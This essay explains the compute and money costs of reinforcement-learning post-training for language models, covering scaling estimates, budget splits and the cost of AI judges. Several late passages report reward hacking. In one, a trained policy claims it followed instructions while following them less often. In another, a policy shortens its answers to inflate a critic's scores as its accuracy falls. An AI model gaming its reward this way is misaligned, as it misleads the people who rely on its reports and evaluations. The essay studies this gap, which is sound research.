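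The usual measure of this waste is *utilisation*, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that goes into useful work. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an estimate for Epoch AI, assume 15–35% for pre-training and 5–20% for RL. They count compute in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic) and convert it into money with this formula:

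$$\text{cost}=\frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second}\times\text{utilisation}\times 3600}\times\text{price per GPU-hour}$$

Nvidia's H800 chip peaks at just under $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. At 2 dollars an hour and 25% utilisation, $10^{24}$ FLOP of pre-training takes 1.1 million GPU-hours and costs about 2.2 million dollars. The same amount of RL at 10% utilisation takes 2.8 million GPU-hours and costs 5.6 million dollars, or 2.5 times as much. The appendix to the estimate uses a lower range for RL, 1–10%, and at 3% the RL would cost nearly 19 million dollars. All these ranges are assumptions, so the factor of 2.5 is only a plausible middle value.

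Better scheduling recovers some of the lost time. Devvrit and colleagues compared two ways of overlapping generation and training. In the more common method, the policy finishes a batch of rollouts, and the training program then makes several updates from it. In PipelineRL, the generating chips never stop. They receive new weights as soon as an update is ready, even in the middle of a rollout, so one version of the policy may start an answer and another may finish it. Both methods levelled off at about the same performance, but PipelineRL reached it with much less compute because the chips spent less time idle.

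The other drawback is that even a very long rollout gives the policy very little information. Cursor reports that its coding agents' rollouts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and that the final reward is a noisy signal of where something went wrong. If an agent calls a tool that doesn't exist and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the mistake barely affects the reward. For Composer 2.5, the company therefore added a second training signal. It inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's token probabilities. It then trains the model to produce those probabilities without the hint. This gives the policy a target for each token of that turn, in addition to the single reward for the whole rollout.

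Successful training also leaves fewer useful problems, since the policy learns nothing more from those it always solves. Devvrit and colleagues permanently dropped any problem that the policy solved at least 90% of the time, which raised the performance their runs eventually reached. Cursor selects and writes harder tasks during the run. When an AI judge provides the reward, it must score every rollout, including those that turn out to teach the policy nothing.

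### Where the 10,000-fold figure comes from

Ord's estimate begins with two charts that OpenAI published in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, against compute on a logarithmic axis. OpenAI varied the compute used for RL in one chart and the inference compute o1 used to answer in the other. A roughly hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

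If a score rises by $s$ points with each tenfold increase in compute, gaining 60 points takes $10^{60/s}$ times as much compute. Scores rose about 30 points with each tenfold increase in inference compute, which gives a multiple of $10^{2}$, or 100. Ord puts the slope for RL at half that, or 15 points, which squares the multiple to $10^{4}$, or 10,000.

This makes the result sensitive to how one reads the chart. A rise from 33% to 66% is 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, which gives a multiple of about 4,300. A later OpenAI chart shows o1 and o3 together gaining 62 points, from about 26% to 88%, over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, which gives about 7,400. All three estimates support the claim that RL needed far more extra compute than inference did for the same gain on this benchmark, but the exact multiple is uncertain.

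Ord checked the estimate against other models. If RL has half the slope of inference, ten times as much RL should improve scores as much as $\sqrt{10}$ (about three) times as much inference. OpenAI had given o3 about ten times as much RL as o1, and o3 reached o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 likewise needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on tests of bug repair and graduate-level science. That would fit another tenfold increase in RL, but Ord infers this increase from the pattern, so the GPT-5 comparison is not an independent test.

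The millionfold figure comes from comparing RL with pre-training. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times more pre-training compute than the one before. Two earlier studies, one about board games, estimated that matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in training compute takes about a thousandfold increase in inference compute, or three tenfold steps. RL gains half as much as inference from each tenfold step, so it would need six, or a millionfold increase. Ord shows how impractical this would be using Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips. Each chip would have to be replaced by five data centers of the original size, and the training would use five years of the world's electricity.

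Ord also argues that RL's early gains came mostly from longer answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, probably shares a base model with Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and it scored only somewhat higher at equal answer lengths. Most of its advantage came from making productive use of about 30 times as many tokens. A developer might pay 1% more to train such a model, then 30 times as much for each answer when running it at its best performance.

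### What the next tenfold increase costs

Let $r$ be RL compute as a fraction of pre-training compute. If the developer keeps pre-training fixed and multiplies RL by ten, total training compute grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1+10r}{1+r}$$

With $r=0.01$ and $r=1$, this formula gives the 9% and 5.5-fold increases mentioned earlier. Ord counts compute, but a company pays for hardware time. If a unit of RL compute costs 2.5 times as much as a unit of pre-training compute, as in the example above, $2.5r$ replaces $r$ in the formula.

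| RL compute ÷ pre-training compute ($r$) | Growth in total compute when RL grows tenfold | Growth in cost, if RL costs 2.5 times as much per FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.09× | 1.22× |
| 0.1 | 1.82× | 2.80× |
| 1 | 5.50× | 7.43× |
| 10 | 9.18× | 9.65× |

The cheap phase therefore ends sooner when measured in money than in compute. If each unit of compute costs 2.5 times as much for RL as for pre-training, RL costs as much as pre-training once $r$ reaches 0.4. A developer that downloads someone else's pretrained model never has a cheap phase, since RL makes up most of its costs from the start.

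In November 2025, Ord estimated that developers had already increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. They can't repeat this, because another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by a similar factor.

### Which parts of the argument survive

Epoch AI objects that the slopes are based on very few data points, all from one company's models, with little information about how those results were produced. It also thinks the slope has probably improved. OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while RL was a small part of the total cost, and developers have since built better and more varied training tasks. In one comparison that Epoch AI cites, performance rose more than twice as steeply with compute under a newer recipe as under GRPO. Those experiments were much smaller than OpenAI's, but they show that the slope could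 depend heavily on the algorithm. If a better recipe doubled RL's slope from 15 to 30 points per tenfold increase in compute, the required increase in compute would fall from 10,000-fold to 100-fold.

Some improvements would help less. An algorithm that reaches each score with half the compute shifts the whole curve sideways without changing its slope, so the next 60 points still take a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

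Epoch AI's other objection is that the price of inference falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the cost of reaching that score fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Epoch AI put the general trend at very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs 50,000 dollars when a model can first do it would cost 500 dollars two years later. Some of the fall may be an artefact of benchmarks, because small models that learned from larger ones do unusually well on them.

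That answers Ord's worry about a lasting burden better than the worry about the frontier. Last year's best performance becomes cheap, but a developer still has to pay the launch price for the next improvement. Epoch AI also concedes that for tasks more inference can solve, buying inference is often more efficient than buying more RL.

None of this affects the cost formula, which is only arithmetic. The 10,000-fold figure is best read as a description of o1 and o3 on competition mathematics. The millionfold figure is much less reliable, because it multiplies two rough exponents. If RL had the same slope as inference, a GPT-sized jump would take a thousandfold increase, which is a thousand times smaller than the millionfold estimate.

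Newer results also weaken the claim that RL's gains come mainly through longer answers. Cognition trained SWE-2 at all its levels of reasoning effort in a single run, and reports that the model outperformed Kimi K3 at every level of cost. The score on Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark rose from 44.2% to 50.0%. On Terminal-Bench 4, which tests work in a computer's command line, it rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, still far below Claude Fable 5.1's 55.8%. These scores don't show how much compute each point of improvement took.

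Ord mentions only in passing that pre-training had stalled, and of his premises this one fared worst. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's own measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). They cover 13 models, tested before any RL on text from OpenAI's codebase, and report *log-perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes this as rare confirmation from inside a closed lab.

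Better prediction doesn't translate directly into better work, though. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), measures of general capability have not sped up as much. Ord thought developers had to choose between RL and longer answers, but if pre-training is improving again, they don't have to rely on those alone.

### Curves that level off

A straight line on a logarithmic axis can't continue forever when the score stops at 100%. Devvrit and colleagues therefore fit an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

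$$R_C-R_0=(A-R_0)\times\frac{1}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here $R_C$ is the share of attempts that succeed after $C$ units of RL compute, and $R_0$ is the share at the start. $A$ is the ceiling that the run would approach with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half of its possible gain, and the exponent $B$ sets how steeply performance rises around that point.

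Suppose a model starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60%, $B=2$ and a midpoint of 5,000 GPU-hours. It reaches 40% after 5,000 hours, 52% after 10,000 and 59.6% after 50,000. Doubling the run to 100,000 hours adds 0.3 points. In general, going from a tenth of the possible gain to nine tenths takes $81^{1/B}$ times as much compute, which is 9 times for $B=2$ and 81 times for $B=1$.

The researchers tested whether the curve could forecast a long run. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours, using a recipe they call ScaleRL. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the rest. For the larger Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted performance up to 45,000. Repeating a ScaleRL run three times gave an error margin of about 0.02 for the curve's estimated ceiling.

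ScaleRL levelled off at 0.61, above four commonly used recipes, including ones from DeepSeek, Mistral and MiniMax. Rounding made a surprisingly large difference. The chips that generate rollouts and the chips that update the model run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the update depends on the ratio of those probabilities. Computing the final layer at higher precision raised the ceiling of an earlier version of the recipe from 0.52 to 0.61.

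The ingredient that sets the ceiling is harder to identify. Most versions of the full recipe with one choice reversed reached nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in how quickly they got there. Even the precision fix mattered little in the 8-billion-parameter model once the other choices were in place, although it still helped Scout. A team can therefore mistake a plateau caused by an engineering fault for the limit of RL.

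Some changes make performance worse when compute is limited but better when there is more of it. Raising the maximum length of an answer from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but raised the performance the model could eventually reach. Larger batches had a similar effect. A better starting model improved both early progress and eventual performance, and Scout surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

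These results don't fully support either side. If a benchmark score ran from 0 to 100% along a sigmoid, Ord's rule that going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much compute would imply an exponent of about 0.3, whereas ScaleRL's was about 2. On the steep part of its curve, a good recipe returns far more per tenfold increase in compute than Ord's rule implies. Near the ceiling, more compute returns almost nothing, and the developer has to change the model, the training problems or the recipe. The experiments were also very small by frontier standards. A cluster of 200,000 chips, like the one that trained Grok 4, uses 100,000 GPU-hours in half an hour.

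A predictable curve would be less reassuring with an AI judge. Devvrit and colleagues measured success by correct answers on new problems of the same kind as those used in training. A developer who fits the same curve to a judge's scores is forecasting the proxy reward. In the arithmetic experiments described earlier, the judge accepted more answers as accuracy fell, so a curve fitted to the acceptance rate would have predicted further improvement.

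Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* that scaling laws need not exist for every environment. They trained agents at Google DeepMind to play two video games, without any language model. Small runs let them predict performance with up to 100 times more compute, but only after they replaced the average game score with an Elo rating, which ranks agents by how often one beats another. In one game, Craftax, the best model size shrank over part of the range as the compute budget increased, then grew again. Developers have less reason to expect a smooth curve for open-ended work, where people disagree even about how to score the results, than for mathematics.

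### Dividing a compute budget

How a developer spends RL compute also affects the return. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips to study how to divide a fixed number of rollouts. The total is

$$C=B_p\times n\times M$$

where $B_p$ is the number of problems in each step, $n$ the number of rollouts per problem and $M$ the number of steps. A budget of 1,024,000 rollouts could pay for 4,000 steps with 32 problems and 8 rollouts each, or 500 steps with 64 rollouts each. The first plan improves faster at the beginning but levels off sooner.

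The best number of rollouts, $n$, rose with the budget until it levelled off. On easy problems this happened at about 512, with no further benefit from values up to 2,048. On hard problems it happened earlier. Extra rollouts made the policy more consistent on problems it could already solve and helped it find rare solutions to those it mostly failed. Devvrit and colleagues had found that the number of rollouts hardly mattered, but they tried only 8 to 32 and kept the total batch size fixed.

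A larger decision is how much compute to give RL. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* by training small language models to play chess. The models first learned to predict moves in human games, then to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. RL then trained them on puzzles, with a reward only if every move was right. To compare ways of splitting the same compute budget, the team stopped pre-training at different points and spent the remaining compute on RL.

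For small budgets, almost all the compute belonged in pre-training, because RL could do little with a weak starting model. As the budget grew, RL deserved more. For a model with 20 million parameters, RL's share in the best results rose from 5% to 32%. The team then fitted a formula to its runs:

$$R=f(L)+g(N,T)\,(\log_{10}C_{\text{RL}}-\log_{10}C_{\text{ref}})$$

$R$ is the share of puzzles the model solves on its first attempt, and $L$ is its prediction error after pre-training. $C_{\text{RL}}$ is the compute spent on RL, and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount. The function $g$ gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. This gain depends on the model's size $N$ and above all on the number of pre-training tokens $T$. Longer pre-training therefore raises performance at a given amount of RL and increases the gain from further RL.

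From this formula, the team estimated that the best share of total compute for RL rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million, which raises $r$ from 0.25 to about 0.39. If RL costs 2.5 times as much per unit of compute, a 28% share of the compute would be nearly half the total cost, and a developer trying to save money would choose a somewhat smaller share.

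Extending this trend to frontier models would be risky. The largest budget in the calculation was $10^{21}$ FLOP, about a hundred thousandth of what a frontier model might use, and the formula holds only while the model is still far from its ceiling. But the link between pre-training and RL also appears outside chess. Shen and colleagues found that more pre-training again led to better results from RL and faster improvement in a mathematics model with a billion parameters. Cursor found that lower pre-training loss led to better performance after RL in a commercial model (Rush, *A technical report on Composer 2*).

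Ord calculates what happens when a developer multiplies RL compute and leaves pre-training unchanged. But if the two work best in proportion, a developer would usually scale up both, and a tenfold increase in the total budget would buy ten times as much of each. That is expensive, but scaling pre-training this way always has been.

The return also depends on how success is measured. In the chess experiments, RL clearly raised the chance that a single attempt would solve a puzzle. In the larger models, it hardly changed the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed, and extra pre-training often improved that chance more. On the hardest puzzles, RL sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that the model had given less than 5%, but it also reinforced wrong moves that the model already preferred. A developer whose users take the first answer therefore gains more from RL than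 one that can generate many answers and check them.

### What developers have spent

RL once accounted for very little training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. From September 2024, reasoning methods made it worthwhile to spend more on post-training. In Epoch AI's example of the early return, a developer spends 200 million dollars on pre-training and 2 million on post-training. With the new methods, the developer could have reached the same performance with only 20 million dollars of pre-training and the same 2 million of post-training.

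Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at a hundredth of pre-training compute would match it in eight months. Epoch AI expected that this pace could not last much more than a year.

| Model | What the figure compares with pre-training | Size relative to pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Most models before September 2024 (Epoch AI) | All post-training | about 1% |
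| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (Devvrit and colleagues) | RL | 3.75% |
| Grok 4 (xAI's chart, as Ord reads it) | RL | about 100% |
| Composer 1.5 (Cursor) | All post-training | more than 100% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | Additional training and RL | about 570% |

The Grok 4 figure comes from a chart in xAI's July 2025 launch video, where the bars for pre-training and RL are about the same size. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not quite using as much compute for RL as for pre-training, but were probably close.

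*Introducing Composer 1.5* describes a coding model that Cursor made by scaling RL 20 times further on the same pretrained model it had used before. Post-training used more compute than pre-training had. Scores on Cursor's internal benchmark kept rising, most of all on difficult tasks. If RL made up nearly all of the post-training compute and roughly equalled pre-training compute, the 20-fold increase in RL slightly less than doubled total training compute. Another 20-fold increase would multiply that total by about 10.5.

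Cursor's *Composer* page attributes 85% of Composer 2.5's compute to additional training and RL, and the rest to Moonshot's work on the base model. The 85% includes further pre-training on code, so RL's share is smaller than the table's last row might suggest. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. That fits the chess result, since a developer that already spends most of its compute on the later stages may gain more from a better base model than from further RL.

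In the newest disclosure, from December 2026, Anthropic stated that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this total includes RL, citing a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, but the disclosure does not give RL's share. Vladimir Nesov notes in a comment there that the largest models could have taken more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, since Anthropic said only "most".

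A ceiling of $10^{26}$ FLOP is only about ten times what Ord gives as typical pre-training compute in the o3 period. Anthropic therefore can't have increased RL compute on these models by anything like Ord's factor of a million, yet they improved a great deal. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That supports Epoch AI's view that old scaling slopes are a poor guide, but it doesn't show that adding compute to an unchanged recipe improves models more than Ord thought.

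Anthropic also released figures that help separate the effects of the two stages of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pre-training loss does not depend on RL. If two models have the same loss but different abilities, the difference must therefore come from something after pre-training. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149.

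Post-training can evidently improve performance more than a better base model does. But o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason at length before answering, so part of their lead comes from the inference compute that Ord emphasises. The evaluations also used different settings for different models.

The returns are becoming harder for outsiders to check. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, warns that complete post-training at the frontier is becoming too expensive for researchers without large budgets, as pre-training had by early 2023. Companies also spend most of their research compute on experiments and other work rather than on the final run. Independent studies will probably have to keep forecasting frontier runs from experiments thousands of times smaller.

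## What the judge costs and what a better one buys

A developer with spare compute can train the policy for longer or score its answers more carefully. The difficulty of this choice depends on the judge's share of the total compute.

### Estimating the judge's share

A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, and about six for each token it trains on. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to compare training methods, and it works for judges too. Suppose the policy and the judge each have $N$ parameters and the policy writes an 8,000-token rollout. Writing the rollout takes $16{,}000N$ operations and training on it takes $48{,}000N$, for a total of $64{,}000N$. The judge reads the rollout once, which takes $16{,}000N$, and writes eight verdicts of 1,000 tokens each, which takes another $16{,}000N$. Judging adds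 $32{,}000N$ operations, or 50% more compute. A judge a tenth of the size would add 5%.

For a judge with $M$ parameters, a rollout of $T$ tokens and $k$ verdicts of $v$ tokens each, the ratio is

$$\frac{\text{judging}}{\text{generating and training}}=\frac{2M(T+kv)}{8NT}=\frac{M}{4N}\left(1+\frac{kv}{T}\right)$$

If a model activates only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. The table changes one assumption of the example at a time.

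| Change to the example | Cost that judging adds |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Judge a tenth the size of the policy | 5% |
| One verdict instead of eight | 28% |
| 10,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, instead of 1,000 in all | 275% |
| Judge rereads the rollout for every verdict | 225% |
| Rollout of 100,000 tokens | 27% |

Hidden reasoning can thus make a judge several times more expensive than the policy it scores. Rereading the same text affects the expense almost as much, but a server can avoid it with *prefix caching*, which stores the work done on a shared text and reuses it for later requests. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked the logs of a judge that examines long agent transcripts and found that each request reused everything from the one before.

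The formula leaves out the question, the rubric and any tools the judge runs. It also counts all operations equally, although chips read a finished rollout much more efficiently than they write a new one. In the example, the judge and the policy write 8,000 tokens each, so judging doubles the slow, token-by-token part of the work. But the judge can write its eight verdicts in parallel, while the policy has to write its rollout in sequence.

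### What training runs show

Checking answers with a program takes almost no time. In the first reinforcement learning stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), computing the rewards took about 11 seconds over 150 steps, while generating rollouts with an 8-billion-parameter policy took an hour.

An AI judge noticeably increases the compute used in training. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes training a search agent with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as judge. The run took 11.7 hours, compared with 8.8 for ordinary GRPO, which the paper reports as a 33% increase. But the judge also occupied a fifth chip, so total chip time rose 66%, from 35.2 to 58.5 hours, even though this judge activates only 5.1 billion parameters per token.

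Computing the reward can take up most of a training step when scoring one output requires generating many others. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), a small model suggests concepts that might help a larger, frozen model solve a problem. To score eight sets of suggestions, the larger model writes 1,024 answers and a judge marks each one. A typical step took 413 seconds, of which generating the answers took about 300, judging them 85 and updating the small model 10.

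Judges that write out their reasoning also use more compute than older reward models that output only a number. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, estimates that they use about five times as much in relatively controlled comparisons.

Published budgets can omit the judge. In *R²-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters to write essays and reports. Their cost breakdown lists 580 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning and 81 dollars for writing the rubrics, but has no entry for the judge, DeepSeek-V3.1. That model activates about 37 billion parameters per token, so by the formula above, reading each answer once would take more operations than an 8-billion-parameter policy needs to write it and train on it.

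### Human and AI graders

The case for AI feedback began with its price. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee et al., 2023) estimated that an AI preference label for a pair of summaries cost 6 cents, including a second judgment with the summaries in reverse order. It estimated that a human label cost 67 cents, based on 304 words at Google Cloud's rate of 11 cents per 50 words. These estimates leave out the cost of training annotators and setting up the AI labeling, and experts would charge more than crowd workers.

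The gap was wider in *HRLAIF* (2024), which used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to label nine answers to a prompt for 0.32 yuan. Having three people compare a single pair cost 6.3 yuan, about 20 times as much. A procedure that worked through math and multiple-choice questions in several stages raised the AI cost to 0.35 yuan and improved the labels' overall accuracy by 9.75%.

By 2026, the price of an AI judgment depended mostly on which model made it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that scored medical answers against rubrics. Claude Opus 4.6, checking one criterion per call, cost $133.20 per 1,000 answers. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 26B, checking up to three criteria per call, cost $0.45. Claude used 3.9 times as many tokens, so most of the 296-fold difference came from the price per token.

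Plesner and colleagues' example run has 96,000 rollouts. At these prices, scoring them would cost about $43 with Gemma and about $12,800 with Claude. Human raters paid at Lee's 2023 rate would cost about $64,000, and doctors would cost far more. People also couldn't return thousands of scores in the few minutes a training step takes.

A developer can send the hardest cases to human annotators and the rest to a model, as Lambert describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Lambert recommends starting with AI feedback but expects larger operations to add human data eventually.

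### Whether an expensive judge trains a better policy

Plesner and colleagues screened 52 judges and chose 12 to train Qwen3 policies with up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions. Three frontier models graded the results. Policies trained with Gemma 4 26B scored on average one point below those trained with the best judge for each test, and achieved 95% of the available improvement. Picking the cheapest judge that agreed with the frontier graders at least 80% of the time led to scores 2.7 points below the best on average, with 82% of the improvement. On one set of medical questions, this method achieved only 46% of the improvement.

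Very weak judges made policies worse, and one of them, LFM2 24B, left the smallest policy well below its untrained score. A judge's agreement with the frontier graders did not fully predict how well the trained policy would do. On hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had almost the same agreement score, about 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemma produced one of the best policies, while the policy trained with Qwen3 8B ended below its starting point. Qwen3 8B was judging a copy of itself, which is a reason to be cautious about self-judging, although DeepSeek also trains its models to judge.

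The results favor cheap judges, but not as strongly as the paper's title suggests. Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma after seeing how the policies trained with it turned out, so a developer choosing a judge in advance might do worse. They also couldn't afford to train a policy with any of the three frontier graders. And a policy can get undeserved high scores from its evaluator as well as its judge, as the invented refusals on Arena-Hard showed.

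In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) study how to divide a fixed compute budget between rollouts, updates and rewards. They trained Qwen2.5 policies on mathematics, using either simple rules or a *process reward model*, which scores the intermediate steps of a solution. For a 3-billion-parameter policy, updates took about 72% of the compute in the best rule-based runs and about 44% in the best runs with a 7-billion-parameter process reward model.

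Wilhelm and Kao warn against reading this as evidence that a better judge calls for fewer updates, and the arithmetic supports them. They trained only a small set of added weights, which they count as using about 85% of the compute of a full update. With two operations per parameter for reading or writing and six for a full update, the updates' shares of compute come out at 72% and 44% whichever run does best. The figures therefore show how much compute the reward model uses, about 40% of the total, rather than how best to divide the budget.

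That spending improved accuracy only slightly. The best policy trained with the process reward model solved 71.4% of 500 test problems, while the best policy trained on final answers alone solved 70.8%, a difference of three problems. Process scores may help more on tasks without an answer key, but this experiment could not test that.

### Spending on the rubric

A developer can also improve the scoring before training begins. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to search for sources and write research reports. To create each rubric, a model first splits a topic into smaller questions and finds documents that answer them. It then writes the research question and its rubric together from that evidence. Most other rubric methods start with a question and ask a model what a good answer should contain, so the rubric can miss things or demand claims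 with little support.

The comparison is with DR Tulu, an earlier agent of the same size that updates its rubrics during training.

| | DeepRubric | DR Tulu |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost | about $1,700 | at least $30,000 |
| GPU-hours of RL | 750 | 9,700 |
| Training steps | 140 | 1,900 |
| Rollouts | 71,680 | 486,400 |
| Average score on three benchmarks | 68.3 | 68.2 |

Rubric quality can't explain all of the saving in compute. DeepRubric used 6.8 times fewer rollouts but 13 times fewer GPU-hours, so each rollout also took about half as many GPU-hours. One likely reason is that its agent searched a local copy of its sources during training, which avoids the delays of searching the web. The training questions also differed.

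To isolate the effect of the rubrics, Zhu and colleagues kept the questions fixed and trained for 75 steps. The average score was 67.1 with evidence-based rubrics, 64.8 with rubrics written from the question alone, and 63.3 with rubrics written after a search based on the question. They also replaced three to five facts in each of 750 reports with plausible errors and had the same judge score both versions. The judge failed to prefer the original 99 times with the search-based rubrics and 46 times with the evidence-based ones.

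The AI calls that built the training data cost 180 dollars, about a tenth of the budget. At two cents per question, this is probably the best-value scoring improvement in these studies, at least for tasks where documents can be used to determine what a good answer should contain.

Scoring can also use more compute by comparing answers with one another. Liu and colleagues' essay writer, trained with GRPO, scored 77.9 on WritingBench when the judge compared each answer with a good reference, up from 75.2 when it graded each answer alone. Comparing every pair in a group quickly requires many comparisons, since 8 answers form 28 pairs and 64 form 2,016. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each answer with a few fixed "anchor" answers, and two anchors reduce the 2,016 comparisons to 128. More anchors and more votes per comparison both improved the policy. AI judges also score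 the writing benchmarks in both papers, so some of these gains could reflect a style that AI judges score highly.

### Judges with tools, and rewards without a judge

Some of a judge's mistakes take little compute to prevent. For example, a language model may miscount the words in an essay, but a short program can count them reliably. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a judge that can write and run Python to check word limits, formats and forbidden terms, and that relies on its own reading for qualities such as relevance. In its training examples, 59% of the judgments involved running a program. The 4-billion-parameter judge chose the better answer more often on average than 8-billion-parameter judges without tools, and training with it produced better policies overall. The policy trained with the most accurate of those larger judges learned to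 claim that it had followed the instructions, and followed them less often than before training.

Judging long agent transcripts requires a different approach. Wan and colleagues judge agents that operate a computer through its screen, where a single task can produce dozens of screenshots. When they gave another judge more screenshots, its accuracy fell and it accepted failed attempts more often, even though the decisive image was always included. Their own judge first turns the transcript into a short text timeline, then queries one screenshot at a time.

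This judge has 9 billion parameters and costs about a hundredth as much as a coding agent based on GPT-5.5 doing the same job. Waiting for it, along with other overhead, still took 18.3 of the 58.5 seconds in each round of interaction. Starting the judging while the computer was still carrying out the agent's actions cut this to 7.9 of 48.8 seconds. Policies trained with this judge had a success rate on the test tasks 3.3 percentage points higher than policies trained on the benchmark's own rules, even though those rules also determined success on the test.

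Li and colleagues remove the separate judge. Some training algorithms use a *critic*, a second network that predicts how likely a partial answer is to succeed. Developers normally discard the critic after training. Li and colleagues trained one on mathematics problems with known answers, froze it, and used its prediction as the reward for further training. After 300 steps, the policy averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks, compared with 41.8% for a policy trained on the true answers and 40.0% for the starting model.

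A 300-step run took 281 GPU-hours instead of 388, because the frozen critic no longer needed updates. GRPO has no critic, so a developer using GRPO wouldn't get this saving. By the formula above, a critic the size of the policy would add about 25% to the compute, half as much as the judge adds with eight verdicts. Producing the critic took another 939 GPU-hours, including validation. Saving 107 GPU-hours per run would make up for that after nearly nine runs, though the same preparation also produced the starting policy.

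The method also needed about 560,000 automatically checked rollouts, which a developer wouldn't have for open-ended tasks. The developer could instead train a critic on an expensive judge's scores, but the critic would learn the judge's biases along with its standards.

### When the scaling curve measures the judge

Li and colleagues' critic also gave longer answers lower scores, even when they were correct. In an early run that used its raw score as the reward, the policy's answers became 73% shorter within 100 steps. The average score exceeded the policy's true accuracy by 0.19 at first and later by 0.70, while accuracy on validation problems fell by 17 percentage points. Subtracting the effect of length from the score and converting it to pass or fail stopped this.

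The same thing can happen with any judge. If a share $a$ of the answers are correct, and the judge accepts a share $t$ of the correct ones and $f$ of the wrong ones, its pass rate is

$$S=at+(1-a)f$$

Suppose $t$ stays at 0.95. With half the answers correct and a false-positive rate of 0.2, the judge passes 57.5% of all answers. If accuracy then falls to 45% while the false-positive rate rises to 0.7, the pass rate climbs to about 81%. A developer who fitted a scaling curve to these pass rates would conclude that they should buy more training, when the money should go to a better judge.

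A developer who relies on such curves can also choose the wrong judge. Wan and colleagues scored every training rollout twice, once with the judge that supplied the reward and once with the benchmark's rules. The table gives the change over 75 steps for one policy model, averaged over three kinds of task.

| Judge supplying the reward | Rise in the judge's pass rate (points) | Rise in the rule-based pass rate (points) |
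|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 |

The CUAJudge run improved more than twice as fast as the SeekJudge run according to the judges' own scores, but only about half as fast according to the rules. The rules make mistakes too, but the policy wasn't training against them in these runs.

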